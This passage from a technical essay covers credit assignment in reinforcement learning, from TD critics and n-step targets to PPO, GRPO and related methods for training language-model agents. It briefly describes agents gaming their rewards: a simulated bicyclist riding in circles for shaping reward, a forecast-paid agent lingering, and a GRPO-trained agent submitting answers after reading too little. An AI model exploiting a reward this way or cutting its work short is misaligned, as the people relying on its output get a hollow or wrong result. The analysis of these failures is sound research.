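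Slow propagation may explain this. Most deep critics take their targets from a copy of themselves that lags behind for stability. Xu and colleagues list a copying rate of 0.005 per update for their robot experiments, which gives a lag of about 200 updates. If the locks used the same rate and values moved back strictly one state at a time, 512 states would take around 100,000 updates and 4,096 states around 820,000, out of the million in each run. Until the updates reach a state, its estimated value can be wrong by thousands. The experiment shows clearly that 1-step critics do badly on long locks, but not how much of their error longer training would have removed.

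### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues then tested agents on four tasks with simulated robots. A robot arm moves eight cubes to target positions in one task and solves puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons in two others. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The agents learned from recordings of undirected behaviour, such as random pick-and-place. These recordings contained up to a billion steps, a thousand times more than usual for this kind of research. Park and colleagues removed other difficulties where they could, by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and dropping goals unlike anything in the data.

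None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Success often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, helped on some tasks but didn't solve them. Other changes, including transformers, larger batches and five times more training, didn't solve them either. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recordings and the software were probably not at fault.

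Training one method's critic on n-step instead of 1-step targets, with the same network, greatly improved results on many tasks. This is the paper's clearest evidence that long chains of estimates were limiting the critic. A method that trains its critic without TD learning also did much better in the maze than the others, which fits this explanation.

One of the four failing methods, plain imitation of the recordings, has no critic, so the critic was not the only problem. Imitation began to work on some tasks when Park and colleagues split the policy in two, with one part choosing a subgoal several steps ahead and the other choosing the actions to reach it. On the eight-cube task, methods without such a split struggled to succeed even once. For these tasks, a distant goal apparently makes the right next action hard to represent, even for an agent that estimates no values.

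Their method, SHARSA, shortens both chains. One imitation model proposes several subgoals, a critic trained with n-step targets picks the most valuable, and a second imitation model supplies the actions. Only SHARSA and a variant of it achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks, though neither mastered all of them. Park and colleagues note that using two levels reduces the accumulation of errors but does not eliminate it, and that n-step targets assume the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches. Recordings of random pick-and-place may satisfy that assumption, since each grasp is competent even when the sequence has no purpose, but recordings of clumsy operators might not.

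### Extending the target only through good actions

Several newer methods try to shorten the chain without learning the mistakes in the logged data. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) analyses critics that score a block of h actions as one decision. The accumulated error then scales with 1/(1−γ^h) instead of 1/(1−γ), or about 100 instead of 1,000 when γ = 0.999 and h = 10. Since the critic scores the whole block, later actions within it no longer distort the value of the first. But an agent that acts in blocks can't react to surprises until the block ends, and it has to search among far more options. For example, a humanoid with 21 controls must choose 168 numbers for each block of eight actions.

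*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps 1-step targets and adds penalties when the critic's estimates conflict with the recorded data. For example, the best achievable return from a given step can't be lower than the reward recorded over the next n steps plus the best achievable return from there. The method outperformed both 1-step and n-step targets in simulated walking and manipulation tasks and added little running time.

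The method of Xu and colleagues, HQL, decides at each recorded action whether to look further. It samples N alternatives from a model that imitates the recordings. If the critic values the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative, the target continues through it for another step. Otherwise the target stops there and uses the critic's estimate. Written as a calculation from the end of the recording backwards, the target is

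Y(t) = r(t) + γ V(t+1) + γ c(t+1) × [Y(t+1) − Q(t+1)]

where Q(t+1) is the critic's estimate for the recorded action at the next step, V(t+1) is its estimate for what the policy would do there, and c(t+1) is 1 if the recorded action passes the test and 0 if it fails. With c always 0 this is the 1-step target, and with c always 1 it is the uncorrected multi-step return.

On the combination lock, HQL had lower errors than both the 1-step and 64-step critics at every length. Across six groups of simulated robot tasks, its mean success rate was 74%, compared with 62% for *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, 49% for 8-step targets and 45% for acting in blocks of eight actions. Looking up to 16 steps ahead without the test did worst on average. Combining the test with blocks of actions raised success to 81%.

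These averages were measured at the end of training, after a million updates on recordings and another million during which the agent also collected its own experience. After training on the recordings alone, HQL averaged 40%, with 1% in a giant maze for a four-legged robot and 10% in the giant humanoid maze. Most of the success in the hardest tasks therefore came after the agent began collecting its own experience.

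It is also unclear whether HQL works by shortening the chain. Xu and colleagues logged how far its targets reached and found that 77% stopped after one step, 17% after two, and none went beyond six. The average was about 1.3 steps. By the first term of their formula, that would reduce the accumulated error by roughly 12%, which seems too little to explain the gap in success. They conclude that choosing the right targets to extend matters more than extending them far, but they don't explain why so few extensions have such a large effect. HQL also uses the critic's ranking of actions to decide where to cut targets, so if the ranking is wrong, it will cut them in the wrong places.

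The robot results provide limited evidence about very long delays because of the discount factors used. Episodes lasted 500 to 4,000 steps, but Xu and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 or 0.995, which gives an effective horizon of only 100 or 200 steps. A second set of tasks comes closer to testing very long delays, with γ = 0.9999 and episodes of up to 5,000 steps. On these tasks, a version of HQL with blocks of 25 actions succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. The 200-step targets did worse than the 100-step targets on seven of the eight tasks, which fits the predicted bias from logged mistakes. However, Xu and colleagues ran each method only once per task and did not include 1-step targets in the comparison.

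### What the board games show

The best-known evidence that learned values can cover a whole task comes from board games. Sutton told Patel that TD-Gammon and AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, used TD learning, while AlphaGo did not. He was particularly impressed that AlphaZero gives up pieces in chess for a positional advantage that helps only much later.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero's critic is trained. The program plays a game against itself to the end and records the result as z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. Training then reduces (z − v)² for positions from the game, where v is the critic's estimate. This is Monte Carlo training rather than temporal-difference training, because the target is the game's actual result and includes no estimate.

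AlphaZero does use its critic in place of the final result when it chooses moves. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and uses the critic to evaluate the positions it reaches, without playing them out. The search favours moves that lead to positions with high evaluations, and training makes the policy more like the search. A piece sacrifice can thus become more likely because the critic evaluates the resulting position highly, long before the game is over. Sutton proposed a similar mechanism for the startup, but AlphaZero's critic learned from finished games. Silver and colleagues trained it for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, almost three billion positions in all (with repeats), which is far more data than startups offer.

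So of the three programs, only TD-Gammon shows that TD learning itself can carry a result back through a whole game, but newer evidence also supports the method. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compared AlphaZero's way of training a critic with 1-step targets in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where solvers can compute the true value of any position. With the same number of training examples, the 1-step critic was substantially more accurate. It also trained stably in Othello and 9×9 Go, where no solver can check the values, although the combination of neural networks, bootstrapping and exploratory moves has a reputation for instability.

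One likely reason is that a finished game gives only one result for all its positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) had already noted that this scarcity of independent results can slow the critic's training. The final result also includes the effects of mistakes made after the position being valued. The 1-step critic avoided those effects by using the game's rules to look at every legal move and taking the value of the best one. Boige and colleagues measured accuracy against perfect play, which favours a critic that assumes the best move over one that averages the results of actual games.

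These games are short, though, with at most 42 moves in Connect Four and 49 in 7×7 Hex. Under the square-root law, 42 steps multiply a typical residual by only 6.5, compared with 64 for a lock with 4,096 states. The critic could also use exact rules and similarities between positions, and the combination lock offers neither. A network that has learned to recognise a winning pattern near the end of one game can apply it much earlier in another, so the value doesn't have to propagate back move by move. The board games are therefore good evidence that TD learning can preserve a horizon of several dozen steps when the network generalises well, but much weaker evidence that it can preserve one of thousands of steps in an unfamiliar task.

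### A theorem about long horizons

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy can grow as slowly as a power of log H, where H is the episode length. Their proof covers *tabular* problems, in which an agent can list every state and action, and assumes that the total reward of an episode can't exceed 1. With high probability, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best possible return. The result disproved a 2018 conjecture by Jiang and Agarwal that the number of episodes must grow at least polynomially with H, even with the same limit on reward. If a task keeps the same states but its episodes become a thousand times longer, the agent needs few additional episodes, though each one takes a thousand times as many steps.

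The bound still depends heavily on the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is |S|⁵ × |A|⁴ / ε³, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10¹⁵ episodes. The theorem is also of little help for a chain or a combination lock, where a longer delay means more states, because with H states the bound grows as H⁵.

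The algorithm gets its result by avoiding the updates that TD critics depend on. It builds a huge set of candidate policies that is certain to contain a nearly optimal one. To evaluate a candidate, it pieces together complete episodes from stored experience. Each time the candidate takes an action, the algorithm looks up an unused record of what happened when an agent took the same action in the same state. It then adds up the rewards, as Monte Carlo evaluation does. Wang and colleagues identify the backward step from one state's value to the previous state's as the main obstacle in earlier proofs.

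A deep critic can't work this way. A robot or a language model almost never returns to exactly the same state, so there are no matching records to combine, and nobody could list all the candidate policies. Still, the theorem shows that a long episode doesn't by itself make learning need many more trials. Park and colleagues cite later results of the same kind when they ask whether deep reinforcement learning could avoid accumulating errors, and they leave the question open.

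## Credit in language-model training, with and without a critic

A language model working on a hard maths problem may write 10,000 tokens before it gets its only reward. If its critic looked one token ahead, the reward would have to pass through more estimates than in the longest combination lock. PPO usually relies on *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which adds up the critic's TD errors from the current step to the end of the episode and gives each one less weight than the one before:

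Â(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

Here Â(t) is the estimated advantage of the action at step t, and δ(t) = r(t) + γ V(t+1) − V(t) is the TD error at that step. The trace parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 only the first TD error counts, so rewards after step t affect the estimated advantage only through the critic's estimate for the next state. At λ = 1 the later estimates cancel, which leaves the observed return minus V(t).

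The values in between are easier to follow when γ = 1 and the only reward, R, comes k steps after the action. GAE then scores the action by

(1−λ) × [V(t+1) + λ V(t+2) + … + λ^(k−1) V(t+k)] + λ^k × R

and subtracts V(t). The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the critic's later estimates and the actual result. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the result has a weight of 0.006 for a token 100 steps before it and about 5×10⁻²³ for a token 1,000 steps before it. The critic's estimates for the next 60 steps get about 95% of the weight.

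### When the decay does harm

These tiny weights would be harmless if the critic were exact. Suppose at token 10 of a 1,000-token solution, the model picks a method that raises its chance of success from 30% to 50%. An exact critic has a TD error of 0.2 at that token, and GAE counts it in full at any λ. The later TD errors come from later choices and luck and average zero, so shrinking them reduces noise without changing the expected advantage.

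*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tasks that end in success or failure, and also bounds the error caused by an inexact critic. If the critic's later estimates are off by at most ε, the expected score of an action is off by at most (1 − λ^k) × ε. This bound is zero at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95 and k = 1,000 it is practically ε, and the expected scores are guaranteed to rank two actions correctly only if their chances of success differ by more than 2ε.

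The delayed-choice task shows how λ differs from a discount factor. With γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and a critic that outputs 0 everywhere, waiting T steps scores 0.95^T and the immediate reward scores 0.1, so the updates favour waiting only for delays of up to 44 steps. A discount factor of 0.95 would set the same limit, and improving the critic would not remove that limit. With γ = 1, a correct critic values the state after waiting at 1, so the first TD error favours waiting at any T. A low λ therefore shortens the credit horizon only to the extent that the critic is wrong, and it does not change the objective horizon.

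Engineers usually train the critic on the same weighted average, so a bad critic is also slow to improve. In an idealised chain where each update moves every estimate fully to its target, the effect of the final reward spreads back about 1/(1−λ) = 20 tokens per update. Covering 10,000 tokens would take about 500 updates, and more at a realistic learning rate.

### Why PPO's answers got shorter

Yuan and colleagues had a problem with a bad critic when they trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. An automatic checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO at λ = 0.95, the model's answers became much shorter and less accurate soon after training began. The checker's score did not depend on length, so the cause had to be in the advantages.

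They traced the problem to the critic's starting point. Engineers commonly start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores finished answers, because both networks read text and output a number. But a reward model is trained only on finished answers, and it tends to score unfinished ones lower the more is missing. A correct critic would rate an unfinished answer by the chance that the model will end up right, which on average doesn't change as the model writes. The copied network's estimates instead rise from token to token, whatever the model writes, and each rise counts as a positive TD error.

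Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 0.001 with every token. At λ = 0.95, this inflates the advantage of a token far from the end by about 0.02, and that of a token with only five rises left by 0.0045. Yuan and colleagues found this larger positive bias for earlier tokens in their own runs and concluded that it pushed the model toward short answers. It is not obvious why it would, because a bonus for early tokens reinforces whatever the model wrote there, whether the answer is long or short. Still, the collapse disappeared when they fixed the critic.

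Yuan and colleagues call their fix value pretraining. They freeze the model, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the actual results before reinforcement learning starts. The critic's error first fell quickly, as it learned the range of possible returns, and then slowly, as it apparently learned which tokens help. The slow stage affected the models' later performance. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, models whose critics had 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining solved 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), respectively. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic with 150 steps had begun to overfit.

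### One λ for the critic and another for the policy

The second change gives the critic and the policy different values of λ. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its target for every token is the actual result. The policy keeps a λ below 1, because noise in the advantages harms the policy more than noise in the targets harms the critic. The two changes make up VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO).

With text limited to about 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6 on AIME, VC-PPO scored 41.9, and GRPO, a method without a critic, scored 35.8. With twice the limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. At the same limit, then, VC-PPO gains about 36 points over PPO and between 6 and 10 over GRPO. VC-PPO's headline result, a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, compares runs with different limits.

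Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Policy's λ | Weight of the final reward 1,000 tokens earlier | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2×10⁻⁴⁶ | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 5×10⁻²³ | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 4×10⁻⁵ | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 29.4 |

At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct effect on tokens more than about 100 steps before the end, so the critic has to supply the credit for those earlier tokens. This setting did 12 points better than giving every token the full result. The improvement is good evidence that a learned critic can carry a late reward back over thousands of tokens, although early tokens may also improve indirectly because all tokens share the same network.

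The evidence that the critic needs λ = 1 is weaker. The test meant to remove the separate λs has the same AIME and general-science scores as the run with the policy's λ at 1.0, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it shows that the policy does better with a lower λ. Testing the critic's λ would require continuing to train a pretrained critic at λ = 0.95.

Yuan and colleagues overstate their case for the separate λs when they claim that plugging in any value function adds no bias to the policy's updates. Their derivation writes the advantage as the weighted average above minus V(t), and then drops V(t). That step is valid because the baseline V(t) doesn't depend on which action the model takes, so it has no effect on the average update. But the weighted average still contains V(t+1), V(t+2) and so on, which do depend on the action, so errors in them can bias the update.

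Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, the result comes 100 steps later, and the critic swaps these two probabilities at every step in between. At λ = 0.95, the better action gets an average score of 0.401 and the worse one 0.599, so training reinforces the worse action. More data will not correct this bias. The later estimates drop out only at λ = 1, where any value function is safe to use. The policy and the critic can use different values of λ, but when the policy's λ is below 1, its updates are only as good as the critic's later estimates. This is a reason to train the critic on actual results.

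*VAPO* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, keeps both changes and sets the policy's λ according to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. With α = 0.05, for example, λ would be 0.95 for a 400-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. The weight of the final reward on the first token is then roughly e^(−1/α) at any length. It no longer shrinks as answers grow, but it can still be tiny, at about 2×10⁻⁹ for α = 0.05 and 0.37 for α = 1. For small α, the critic still has to carry the result most of the way. With this rule and several other changes to PPO, VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, more than ten points above the best earlier results without a critic from the same base model.

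### Can critics rank early actions?

A higher score on AIME is only indirect evidence about a critic. Liu and colleagues tested critics directly in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They stopped an agent partway through an episode, sampled several possible next actions, and let the agent continue from each one several times. Averaging the results for each action gave an estimate of its value without using the critic. They then checked how often an ordinary PPO critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as these estimates.

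They divided the stopping points into near, middle and far by the number of steps left. The critic's *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant, fell from near to far in both environments. The ordering of actions also got worse, and was close to chance at far points. During training, the ordering improved unsteadily, while the critic's loss fell early on and then rose.

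A critic can have high explained variance without ordering actions correctly, and training the policy depends on the ordering. For example, a critic that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones may predict success fairly well, but it gives every action within a task the same score, so it can't assign credit among them.

These results come from small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and short episodes. By the end of training, episodes averaged about 7 steps in WebShop and 19 to 28 in ALFWorld, so a "far" point in WebShop may be only five steps from the end. The distance in tokens is much greater, because each step is a whole response with its own reasoning. The critic already performs poorly at these distances, which suggests it would also perform poorly on tasks with hundreds of steps.

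Early actions may also matter less because the agent still has time to recover from a bad one, which could explain part of the decline. If two actions lead to success 50% and 52% of the time, it takes about 5,000 continuations from each to separate them by two standard errors. With far fewer, the reference ordering is nearly random, and even an exact critic would seem to rank actions at random. Near-chance ordering at points far from the outcome therefore doesn't show how much useful credit the critic was missing.

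To improve the critic, Liu and colleagues add a second output that predicts the probability of success. Their method, SCALE, applies the GAE formula to changes in this probability and adds the result to the ordinary advantage. The added term gets less weight when recent predictions have been poor, and none when they have been no better than always guessing the average success rate. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 80.4% and 68.7% for PPO.

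It is less clear how much of this gain comes from better credit. On BFCL-v4, a benchmark in which the model calls software functions, SCALE scored 51.75. It scored 46.25 when the second output was trained but not used for credit, and 43.25 without the second output. Removing the second output should in principle leave ordinary PPO, but ordinary PPO scored only 36.25. Some other difference between the two programs may therefore explain almost half of the gain. Using only one-step changes in the success probability gave 39.75, worse than not using them at all. This fits the theory, since a one-step change depends entirely on the critic.

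### GRPO gives every token the same credit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, doesn't use a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and these attempts form a group. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt gets that same advantage.

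Suppose two of eight attempts at a task succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of a successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and every token of a failed one gets −0.58. (Dividing by the sample standard deviation instead would give +1.62 and −0.54.) If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

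GRPO's credit does not decay with distance from the reward, so the first token gets as much credit as the last. In the delayed-choice task, if two of eight attempts wait and six take the 0.1 reward, the ones that wait each get +1.73 and the others −0.58, for any T. As long as some attempts wait, GRPO's credit horizon can reach the start of the episode without a critic having to learn anything first.

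But GRPO doesn't identify which steps led to the reward, so a wrong turn in a successful attempt gets full credit, like a blunder in a won chess game. Over many attempts such errors average out, because good steps turn up more often in successes, but how well they average out depends on the number of attempts.

A simple calculation suggests that the number of attempts needed grows with the length of the answer. Suppose only one token affects the result. Its average contribution to the update is the same however long the answer is. Every other token adds noise that averages zero, and if these contributions are roughly independent, their total variance is proportional to the length. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies that variance by 100, so the model needs about 100 times as many attempts to learn the decisive token equally reliably. Real answers should require somewhat fewer attempts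 than this, because the preceding text nearly determines many of the tokens, and those add almost no noise.

The AIME results fit this picture. GRPO scored 35.8 and VC-PPO with the policy's λ at 1 scored 29.4, and both give every token the full result. VC-PPO with λ = 0.99 scored 41.9. However, a critic doesn't always help. In the ALFWorld tests of Liu and colleagues, ordinary PPO did far worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (54.4% against 72.8%) and slightly better with a 7-billion-parameter one (80.4% against 77.6%).

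### Agents that submit too early

Credit that stays undiminished over a delay doesn't guarantee a patient agent either. In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of long task: applying statutes to a case, answering questions by searching a collection of documents, and finding the code that a software issue concerns. When its text grew too long, the agent condensed it into notes and continued from those, a step called *compaction*.

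Late in training, the number of tool calls per episode fell sharply on all three. The agent increasingly submitted an answer right after compaction, even when it had not finished reading. In one saved episode, the agent was asked whether a married woman who filed her taxes separately could deduct $12,000. It read one file and found a rule that sets the deduction to zero if either spouse itemizes. It then submitted the wrong answer without checking whether either spouse had itemized, having used only one of its ten allowed tool calls.

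Jiang and colleagues suggest that GRPO's uniform credit can easily reinforce premature submissions. On a yes-or-no question, a hasty guess is right about half the time, and a lucky guess gets the same credit as a careful answer. They did not test this explanation separately, but agents trained on the same tasks with two methods that assign credit more locally kept their tool use near its initial level. Behaviour alone is also weak evidence about the objective, since the GRPO agent became hasty with no discount and no reward for finishing early.

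### Restarting from the middle

One of the two methods, VinePPO, estimates intermediate values without a critic. It returns to a point in the middle of an attempt, lets the model continue from there several times, and averages the results. The credit for a stretch of text is the change in this average from the start of the stretch to its end. Because the value estimates are Monte Carlo estimates, they are right on average at any distance from the end of the attempt.

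Accurate estimates take a lot of computation, though. If a segment raises the chance of success from about 50% to 60%, VinePPO needs about 200 continuations from each end of the segment to separate the two values by two standard errors. Even ten continuations from each of 20 points would require about 100 extra episodes' worth of text, since the average continuation covers half an episode. VinePPO also has to restore the environment to its earlier state, which is easy for a maths solution and possible for a copy of a code repository, but impossible for a company that has been run for ten years.

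Jiang and colleagues limited VinePPO to one continuation per point to match GRPO's budget, so each value estimate was a single result. With the 9-billion-parameter model, VinePPO scored below GRPO on all three tasks, for example 46.6% against 48.2% on document search. These scores are little evidence of how VinePPO would do with a larger budget.

FOCUS, the other method, combines a critic with continuations and chooses where to spend them. After a first set of attempts, it scores each point that follows a compaction by how much another continuation there should reduce the critic's error. That is different from going where the critic is least certain. With one observed result per point and the settings they used, the score is

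d × (1 + d) / 24

where d is the gap between the critic's prediction and the result. If an attempt fails after the critic gave it a 95% chance, the score is 0.077, while a prediction of 50% scores only 0.031. FOCUS therefore spends its first continuations where the critic was confident and apparently wrong.

The method then refines the critic's prediction at a point using the results of n continuations from there. The refined value gives the critic's prediction a weight of 1/(n+1) and the average result of the continuations a weight of n/(n+1). The advantage of a segment is the refined value at its end minus the refined value at its start. The critic also trains on the continuation averages, so later attempts benefit too.

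This scheme also decays credit for earlier segments. If an attempt fails after the critic predicted 0.95 at every point, and FOCUS has sampled no further continuations, the refined value is 0.475 at the last point, 0.71 at the one before and 0.83 at the one before that. The last segment gets an advantage of −0.475, the one before it −0.24, and the one before that −0.12. Credit for the surprise halves with each earlier segment, much as it would under GAE with λ = 0.5 per segment. That decay is tolerable in an episode with few compactions, and extra continuations from early points reduce it. In a longer episode, the early segments would again depend mostly on the critic.

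With the 9-billion-parameter model, FOCUS answered 55.4% of the document-search questions, 7.2 points more than GRPO (90% interval 2.4 to 12.1), and 56.5% of the legal ones, 4.1 points more (0.6 to 7.7). Its lead on the coding task was within the noise, as was its two-point lead on the legal tasks with a 27-billion-parameter model, which solved 73.4% of them before training. Where to restart seems to matter, since placing the extra continuations at random lowered the smaller model's legal score to 52.7%, about the same as GRPO. But a rival rule, restarting at points likely to produce both successes and failures, reached 55.9%, so the evidence favours FOCUS's formula only slightly.

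### Mixing two kinds of comparison

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GACA, which localizes credit without a critic or extra continuations. It builds on GiGPO, an earlier method that finds moments when different attempts at the same task reached the same observation, such as the same shelf in a household task. GiGPO compares the returns that followed those moments to calculate a separate advantage for each step. The comparison is approximate because the agents may have acted differently before reaching the shelf, and one may already hold the object it needs.

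GACA mixes this step-level advantage with the episode-level advantage of GRPO:

advantage = (1 − w) × episode-level + w × step-level

The weight w depends on how surprising the agent's response was compared with the rest of the episode, measured by the average improbability of its tokens under the agent's own policy. An average response gets w = 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising gets w = 1. The rationale is that an agent tends to produce improbable responses where it has real alternatives, and that local comparisons are most useful where those alternatives lead to different results. Both are assumptions, since an agent can also be unsure about wording that doesn't affect the result.

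On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85.9% success with episode-level credit alone and 84.6% with step-level credit alone. The best fixed mixture, half of each, reached 93.1%, and the adaptive mixture reached 96.9%. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining the two signals rather than from adapting the mixture, which suggests that their errors differ enough to offset each other.

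Another test shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each episode, which lowered success from 96.9% to 88.5%. But a constant w of 0.75, close to the adaptive method's average, reached 92.4%, so the shuffling itself does harm. The 4.5-point gap between the constant and adaptive weights is a better measure of what the surprise score adds. That gap may still overstate the benefit, because the 96.9% comes from a single trained model at its best checkpoint, chosen on the same 128 tasks used to calculate the score.

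The step-level part also reintroduces discounting, because it compares discounted returns, which favour faster successes. Suppose only two attempts share an observation, and both succeed, one after 10 more steps and the other after 20. If the method subtracts the average of their returns and divides by the standard deviation, as it does on ALFWorld, the faster attempt gets a step-level advantage of +1 and the slower one −1. This happens at practically any discount factor below 1, because the division removes the size of the difference. A slow success can therefore get the same step-level penalty as a failure, even though the task rewards only success.

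## Outcome predictors as baseline, as bootstrap target and as reward

During training, engineers can subtract a forecast of success from the observed return as a *baseline*, use it as a *bootstrap target* in place of rewards that haven't arrived, or give it to the agent as the reward. An error in the forecast doesn't change the average update when the forecast is a baseline, but it can push updates in the wrong direction when the forecast is a bootstrap target. When the forecast is the reward, the error becomes part of what the agent learns to pursue.

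Suppose an agent completes a task in three actions. An outcome predictor puts its chance of success at 0.2 before the first action, 0.5 after it and 0.4 after the second. The third action completes the task and earns a reward of 1. With no discount, the actions score as follows:

| Use of the forecast | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: final outcome minus the forecast before the action | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
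| Bootstrap target: change in the forecast, with the outcome at the end | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Reward: forecast after the action, with the outcome at the end | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The changes in the middle row add up to 0.8, which is the outcome minus the first forecast, because the forecasts in between cancel. If the forecast after the first action had been 0.9, the changes would be +0.7, −0.5 and +0.6, and the sum would still be 0.8. So the intermediate forecasts affect how credit is divided among the actions, but not the total credit for the episode.

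### Why a wrong baseline is harmless on average

With a baseline, a policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters after each action by

(G − b(s)) × ψ(s, a)

where G is the observed return, b(s) is the forecast for the state, and ψ(s, a) is the parameter change that makes the action more likely. Written out, ψ(s, a) is ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of the action and ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters. The average contribution of the baseline is then, apart from its minus sign,

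Σ π(a|s) × b(s) × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

with the sums running over all actions. The probabilities always add up to 1, so no parameter change can raise or lower their sum, and the baseline drops out whatever its value.

In the delayed-choice task, suppose that a single parameter controls the choice and the agent currently waits a quarter of the time. Then ψ is +0.75 for waiting and −0.25 for taking the 0.1, and the average update is

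0.25 × 0.75 × (1 − b) − 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.1 − b) = 0.169

in favour of waiting. It is 0.169 whether b is 0, 0.5 or −1,000.

A bad baseline adds noise to an agent's updates, though they still point the right way on average. If an agent picks evenly between two nearly equal actions and succeeds half the time, the variance of its updates is proportional to 0.25 plus the square of the baseline's error. With an error of 0.4, the agent needs about 1.6 times as many episodes to learn as reliably as it would with no error, and with an error of 5 it needs about 100 times as many. A bad baseline can shorten the credit horizon in practice because the weak effects of early actions get lost in the noise.

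The noise can also do lasting damage. With a baseline of 0, each time the agent in the delayed-choice task takes the 0.1, the update makes that choice more likely, since 0.1 is more than 0. The average update still favours waiting, but only because the rarer episodes in which the agent waits produce much larger updates. After an unlucky run without any such episodes, the agent may wait so rarely that it takes a very long time to recover.

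The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action taken. GRPO slightly violates this requirement because the group average it subtracts includes the attempt's own reward. With eight attempts, this shrinks the average update by an eighth but doesn't change its direction, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

### Errors in a bootstrap target

A bootstrap target uses the forecast for the state after the action, so the proof no longer applies. An error that is the same after every action still cancels, as it would in a baseline, but an error that differs between actions biases the average update. Language-model critics introduce this bias at any λ below 1.

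Large errors in a critic's values can be harmless if they don't change how the options rank. In the delayed-choice task, waiting leads to a certain reward of 1, so a critic that values the state after waiting at 0.3 is badly wrong. The updates still favour waiting, because 0.3 is more than the small reward of 0.1. If the critic values that state at 0.05, the updates favour the small reward, and more episodes won't correct this unless the critic also learns from them.

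When an outcome predictor serves as a baseline or a bootstrap target, the policy is still trained to maximize the real reward. A bootstrap target uses a critic's estimate in place of later rewards, and training moves that estimate toward those rewards when they arrive. When the prediction is itself the reward, nothing in the policy's training corrects its errors.

### Paying the forecast

The most direct way to turn a forecast into a reward is to give the agent the forecast as its reward at every step. In the example, the three actions would receive 0.5 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.9. An agent that reached a forecast of 0.5 and then did nothing for ten steps would receive 5. With no time limit and γ = 0.99, staying there forever would give a discounted return of 50. A chess program rewarded this way would learn to reach a winning position and then avoid giving checkmate.

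Engineers ran into a similar problem early on when they gave an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle extra reward for progress toward a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles because it earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty for riding away.

Paying the change in the forecast removes the incentive to linger, because the forecast doesn't rise while nothing happens, and a loop that raises it must also bring it back down. Sutton's explanation of chess has the same structure, since the rise in the predicted chance of winning is what reinforces the move. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such a bonus is safe. Let Φ(s) be any function that assigns a number to each state, called a *potential*. Adding

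F(s, s⁺) = γ Φ(s⁺) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s⁺ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that the discounted bonuses cancel in the same way as the changes in the example. Over an episode of T steps they add up to

γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(first state) is left, and no action can affect that. This is true whether the potential is an accurate forecast or random numbers.

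The result holds only if the agent still receives the original reward and optimises the whole return, and if the bonus uses the same γ as the objective. If the bonus were the plain difference between forecasts, without the factor γ, an agent with γ = 0.99 could raise the forecast by 0.3, let it fall back ten steps later, and gain a net 0.03 each time, because the discount shrinks the later loss.

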